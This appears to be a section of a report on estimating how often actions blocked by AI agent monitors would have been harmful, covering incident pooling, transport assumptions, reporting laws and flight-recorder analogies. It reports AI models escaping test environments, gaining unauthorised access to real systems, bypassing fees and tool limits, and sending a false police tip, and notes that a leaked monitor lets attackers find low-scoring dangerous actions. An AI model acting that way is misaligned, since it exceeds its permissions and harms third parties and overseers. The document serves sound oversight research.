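An operator can also use real incidents from other operators. But a proposed action normally causes an incident only if no gate stopped it, so the pooled incidents would be the actions that each gate missed. If 50 operators each had the record in the running example, they could pool 500 harms, but their 50,000 blocked actions would still have no outcomes, so the group would know no more about its recall than one operator alone.

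Pooling incidents helps with blocked actions only where one system allowed what another blocked. Suppose operator A's gate blocks harmful deletions but misses data leaks, and operator B's gate does the opposite. A then has examples of leaks and B has examples of harmful deletions, so if they exchange incidents, both can train their monitors on both kinds of harm. If both operators used A's gate, they would both miss leaks, and the exchange would give them more examples of leaks but none of harmful deletions.

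Incident reports also can't show that a gate is blocking harmless actions. If A blocks a kind of command that B runs every day without trouble, B has no incident to report, so A would need B's records of ordinary work to find this out.

### Carrying a harm rate from one system to another

Suppose that in the running example (system A), all the blocked actions and all the harmful ones are deletion commands. A's agent proposed 5,500 deletions. The gate blocked 1,000, of which 100 would have done harm, and allowed 4,500, of which 10 did harm. System B allowed 10,000 deletions, of which 200 (2%) did harm.

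Applying B's 2% to A's 1,000 blocked deletions underestimates how many are harmful, because 2% is the average for all deletions and the blocked ones are those that A's monitor rated most dangerous. The estimate is 20 harmful deletions when there are really 100, which puts A's recall at 67% instead of 91%. This error occurs even though the overall rate is also 2% in A, where 110 of 5,500 deletions are harmful.

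Carrying a rate from one system to another requires a transport assumption:

P(Y(1) = 1 | x, system A) = P(Y(1) = 1 | x, system B)

The assumption is that the same action in the same context is equally likely to do harm in either system. The obvious calculation replaces x, everything the monitor sees, with the single word "deletion", so it also assumes that A's blocked deletions are no more dangerous than other deletions.

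If A counts all the deletions its agent proposed, it can avoid this extra assumption:

H = r · n − m = 2% × 5,500 − 10 = 100

Here r is B's harm rate, n is the number of deletions proposed in A, and m is the number of harms among the deletions A allowed. Chance alone would typically throw this estimate off by about 13.

If B shares the actions and their context, A can instead run its own monitor on B's 10,000 deletions. If the two systems receive similar deletions, A's gate would have blocked about 1,818 of them, and about 182 of those did harm. That 10% rate again gives 100 harmful actions among A's 1,000.

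| Use of B's data | What A needs | Estimated harmful actions among A's 1,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Apply B's 2% to A's blocked deletions | B's harm rate | 20 |
| Apply 2% to all of A's deletions, then subtract the harms A saw | B's harm rate and A's total count | 100 |
| Score B's deletions with A's monitor | B's actions, context and outcomes | 100 |

The last two methods fail if deletions are more dangerous in one system than in the other. They may well be, because operators tend to allow an action where it is safe. For example, B may allow deletions because it copies its databases every hour. If A keeps no such copies and 6% of its deletions would do harm, 320 of its blocked deletions are harmful, but counting still gives 100. Contraction compares lenient and strict judges who receive similar cases, but nobody assigns customers to operators at random, so the two systems may receive different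 cases.

### Checking whether the rate carries over

Comparing A and B on deletions that A's gate allows tests part of the transport assumption, because both systems have outcomes for these. In the example, A had 10 harms in 4,500 such deletions and B had about 18 in 8,182, a rate of 0.22% for both. If A had 40 harms instead of 10, the comparison would have shown that B's rate was a poor guide to A's.

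Agreement between the two rates is weaker evidence than disagreement would be. With only 10 harms, A's underlying rate could be half of B's or nearly double it. The comparison also covers only low-scoring deletions. Backups might make little difference to those deletions, for instance because most of the deletions remove temporary files, but a great deal of difference to the ones that A blocks.

To check B's 10% harm rate for high-scoring deletions, A needs a few outcomes of its own, from random releases or snapshot re-runs. If 5 of 50 re-runs end in harm, B's rate looks reasonable, but if 30 do, it is far too low. Data from a third operator, C, that also allows deletions would show how much the rate varies. If high-scoring deletions do harm 10% of the time in B and 40% in C, A has little reason to rely on either figure.

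### What operators report today

The main public and legal reporting schemes don't collect the counts these calculations need. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news stories, accepts cases of "near harm" as well as harm. The OECD's monitor gathers news stories automatically and also tracks hazards, which the OECD defines, according to the trade association techUK, as events that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. A blocked command to delete a hospital's records would fit that definition, but journalists rarely hear about commands that never ran, so collections based on news will contain few of them.

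The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident more narrowly, as one that results in harm such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). *Article 73* (European Commission) requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. It doesn't mention near misses, and an action that a gate blocked doesn't meet the definition.

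A separate code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter (European Commission, 2025) defines a near miss as a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. Developers who sign the code agree to include nine kinds of information in their incident reports. The last is any pattern that seems connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. The initial report needs only the first seven, so the near-miss data may not arrive until the final report, which is due within 60 days of the developer resolving the incident. This reporting measure doesn't require developers to report a near miss that has no connected incident, nor does it require them to report how many actions the model took.

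Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points to three other measures in the code that have developers consider near misses in their own risk assessments. He compares these measures to a second tier of tracking below the formal reports, but he overlooks the measure on incident reports, which can bring near-miss data to the regulator.

California's SB 53, which defines "catastrophic risk", gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Most kinds of qualifying incidents involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. However, an incident can qualify without actual harm if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A blocked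 attempt could therefore qualify.

According to the legal database Counsel Stack, a California incident report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. These items help an official understand one case, but they don't show how many similar actions the model took without causing harm.

| Scheme | Blocked attempts | Near misses | Exposure counts |
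|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | If they become public | Yes | No |
| OECD monitor | If they reach the news | Yes, as hazards | No |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | No | No | No |
| EU code of practice | If connected to a serious incident | If connected to a serious incident | No |
| California's SB 53 | Some cases of deception | Some cases of deception | No |

In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Much of this sharing is private, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes counts of blocked actions.

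Public disclosures can already be useful without such counts. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's account of models escaping a sealed test environment prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It later used details of OpenAI's incident to build simulated tests for its own models.

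Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) could serve other operators in the same way. It describes four kinds of action: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing a token or fee that protected data, and using link shorteners to evade the limits of a web tool. Another operator could test whether its monitor detects the use of link shorteners, but it couldn't estimate from a set of examples how often to expect it.

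### Reports and flight recorders

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries. It describes such systems along seven dimensions, including who reports, how close to harm an event must come to be reported, and whether reporters stay anonymous. These choices affect which incidents get pooled. To calculate a rate, an analyst also needs exposure, the number of occasions when the incident could have happened.

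Since 1976, NASA has run an aviation reporting system through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others can describe safety problems in confidence. Their reports often explain why something went wrong, but they can't show how often it does. For example, if reports of unstable approaches, in which an aircraft comes in to land too fast or too high, rise from 50 to 100 in a month, there may have been twice as many of these approaches, or crews may have become more willing to report them. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can also usually avoid a penalty, so pilots have more reason to report these violations than other mistakes.

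Many airlines also analyse data from the recorders on their aircraft, and since 2007 a US Federal Aviation Administration programme has pooled this data across airlines. Recorders capture routine approaches as well as bad ones, so the measured rate of unstable approaches doesn't depend on what crews choose to report. If 3,000 of 100,000 recorded approaches are unstable, the rate is 3%, and each airline can compare its own rate with the pooled one.

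Flight data also have censored outcomes. When a crew abandons an unstable approach and climbs away, nobody learns how the landing would have gone. But crews continue to land after about 97% of unstable approaches, according to research by the Flight Safety Foundation, so analysts can see how most of them end. If a gate stopped every unstable approach, analysts could still count them accurately but couldn't learn how any of them would have ended.

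### A minimum record

A gate already scores every proposed action, so an operator can count exposure more easily than an airline can. For pooling, each operator would need much the same record as for random release, plus the exposure:

| Field | Example for a blocked deletion | Use in a pool |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The full delete command | Lets other operators score it with their own monitors |
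| Context | The user's request, the agent's underlying model, earlier blocks, and whether a backup exists | Shows whether two deletions are comparable |
| Gate version | Monitor 4, threshold 0.94 | Separates a change in the gate from a change in the agent |
| Score | 0.97 | Shows where the action stood in the operator's own ranking |
| Propensity | 0% | Identifies outcomes that must come from another system |
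| Exposure | 5,500 deletions proposed this month, 1,000 blocked | Turns a number of harms into a rate |
| Outcome | Unknown, because the gate blocked it | Keeps a missing outcome from looking like a harmless one |

Operators could share a sample of their ordinary actions instead of all of them. In the running example, A could share its 10 harms, its 1,000 blocks and a random 1% of the 998,990 harmless actions it allowed, or about 11,000 records in total. Other operators would give each sampled harmless action a weight of 100.

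Even this much sharing may be unacceptable, because commands and their context can contain customer data, passwords or working attack methods. In its October account, Anthropic left out the names of affected organisations and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. California's incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may omit trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025).

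Removing sensitive details can also make the records useless. If B replaces every database name with a placeholder, A's monitor can't tell a test copy from the production database. Instead, B could run A's monitor on B's complete records and send back only the number of deletions A would have blocked (1,818) and the number of harms among them (182). But B would then have a copy of A's monitor, which an attacker could use to find dangerous actions with low scores. A trusted third party could hold both the monitor and the records.

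### Denominators and missed incidents

A large denominator can make an incident look far rarer than it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. After finding a fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

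Three incidents in 141,000 is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million, so the rates differ by a factor of about 2,600. The larger search included training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and such an incident was probably impossible in much of this material. To predict what Claude would do in a cybersecurity test with accidental internet access, an analyst should count only the tests that had such access.

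An incident rate with a well-defined denominator can still come from unusual conditions. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21% (95% interval about 11% to 35%). But the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The rate is therefore a poor estimate for a customer's coding agent, which has different tasks and more safeguards.

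Analysts also underestimate risk when operators don't notice every harm. If B notices only 100 of its 200 harmful deletions, its apparent rate falls to 1%, and the estimate for A's blocked actions falls from 100 to 45. Anthropic's initial search missed its fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Before last summer's incidents, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts afterward. An operator that searches more thoroughly will report more incidents and may look more dangerous than one that searches very little.

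A new gate can have the opposite effect. After the July disclosures, Anthropic deployed a classifier for its test environments that blocks escape attempts before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An attempt that would previously have become an incident now becomes an alert. If incidents then fall, the models may be attempting fewer escapes, or the classifier may be blocking them. Pooled incidents alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a count of alerts could.

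### One event, several reports

The number of reports can be larger or smaller than the number of incidents. The UK institute published an account of its nine runs in August, and Anthropic discussed them in posts in August and October. A database that counted each publication as an incident would count the same runs several times. Counting reports can also undercount incidents, because the European Commission's code lets a developer cover several similar incidents in one report. A pooled dataset needs an identifier for each event and a rule for deciding whether nine runs of one test are nine events or one.

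Operators also differ on what counts as an incident rather than a minor mistake. OpenAI filed a serious-incident report with the European Commission after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis argues that the event doesn't obviously meet the AI Act's definition, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure stopped working. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may encourage companies to report doubtful cases. In the same situation, another company could reasonably decide not to file, and its record would then look cleaner.

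A false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to a local police department is another borderline case. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model as writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description near a homicide. One operator might classify this as harm to an investigation and another as a harmless form submission. An analyst can later apply one definition to the whole pool if operators record what happened and how much damage it did, rather than only whether each event met their own threshold.

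*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents happened and where the EU was affected. The answers won't show whose models are more dangerous unless both companies define incidents the same way and search for them equally thoroughly. The Commission would also need to know how many comparable runs each company searched.

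### When many systems share a model

Many operators build their agents on the same few base models, so their failures aren't independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a base model has a flaw that will cause serious harm in all 100 systems built on it. Each system then has a 1% chance of harm, the same as in a group of 100 unrelated systems with a 1% risk each. But the chance that no system fails is 99% with the shared model, compared with 37% for the unrelated systems. A clean record would therefore be some evidence of safety if the systems were unrelated, but it is almost no evidence when they share a model.

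Statisticians describe this loss of information with an effective number of systems:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of systems and ρ is the correlation between failures in any two of them. With 100 systems, the effective number is about 9 if the correlation is 0.1 and about 2 if it is 0.5.

Shared test environments cause the same problem. All four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September occurred in tests built by one outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. They provide four examples of what Claude did in that situation, but because they share a source, they provide much less evidence of how often such situations arise than four independent incidents would.

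Pooling is also less useful when operators share a gate. If most of them use the standard gate that comes with a popular coding agent, their systems all block roughly the same actions, and few systems have the outcomes that the others lack. With gates from different suppliers, more of the actions blocked on one system would run on another, so the pool would include their outcomes. But some of those actions would be harmful ones that the standard gate would have stopped, so making the pool more varied is not a good enough reason to weaken a gate.

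Operators can test how well a monitor works on an unfamiliar base model by holding out every system built on one base model, training the monitor on incidents from the remaining systems, and testing it on the held-out ones. A random split would put incidents from the same base model in both the training and test sets, which would overstate how well the monitor works on new models.
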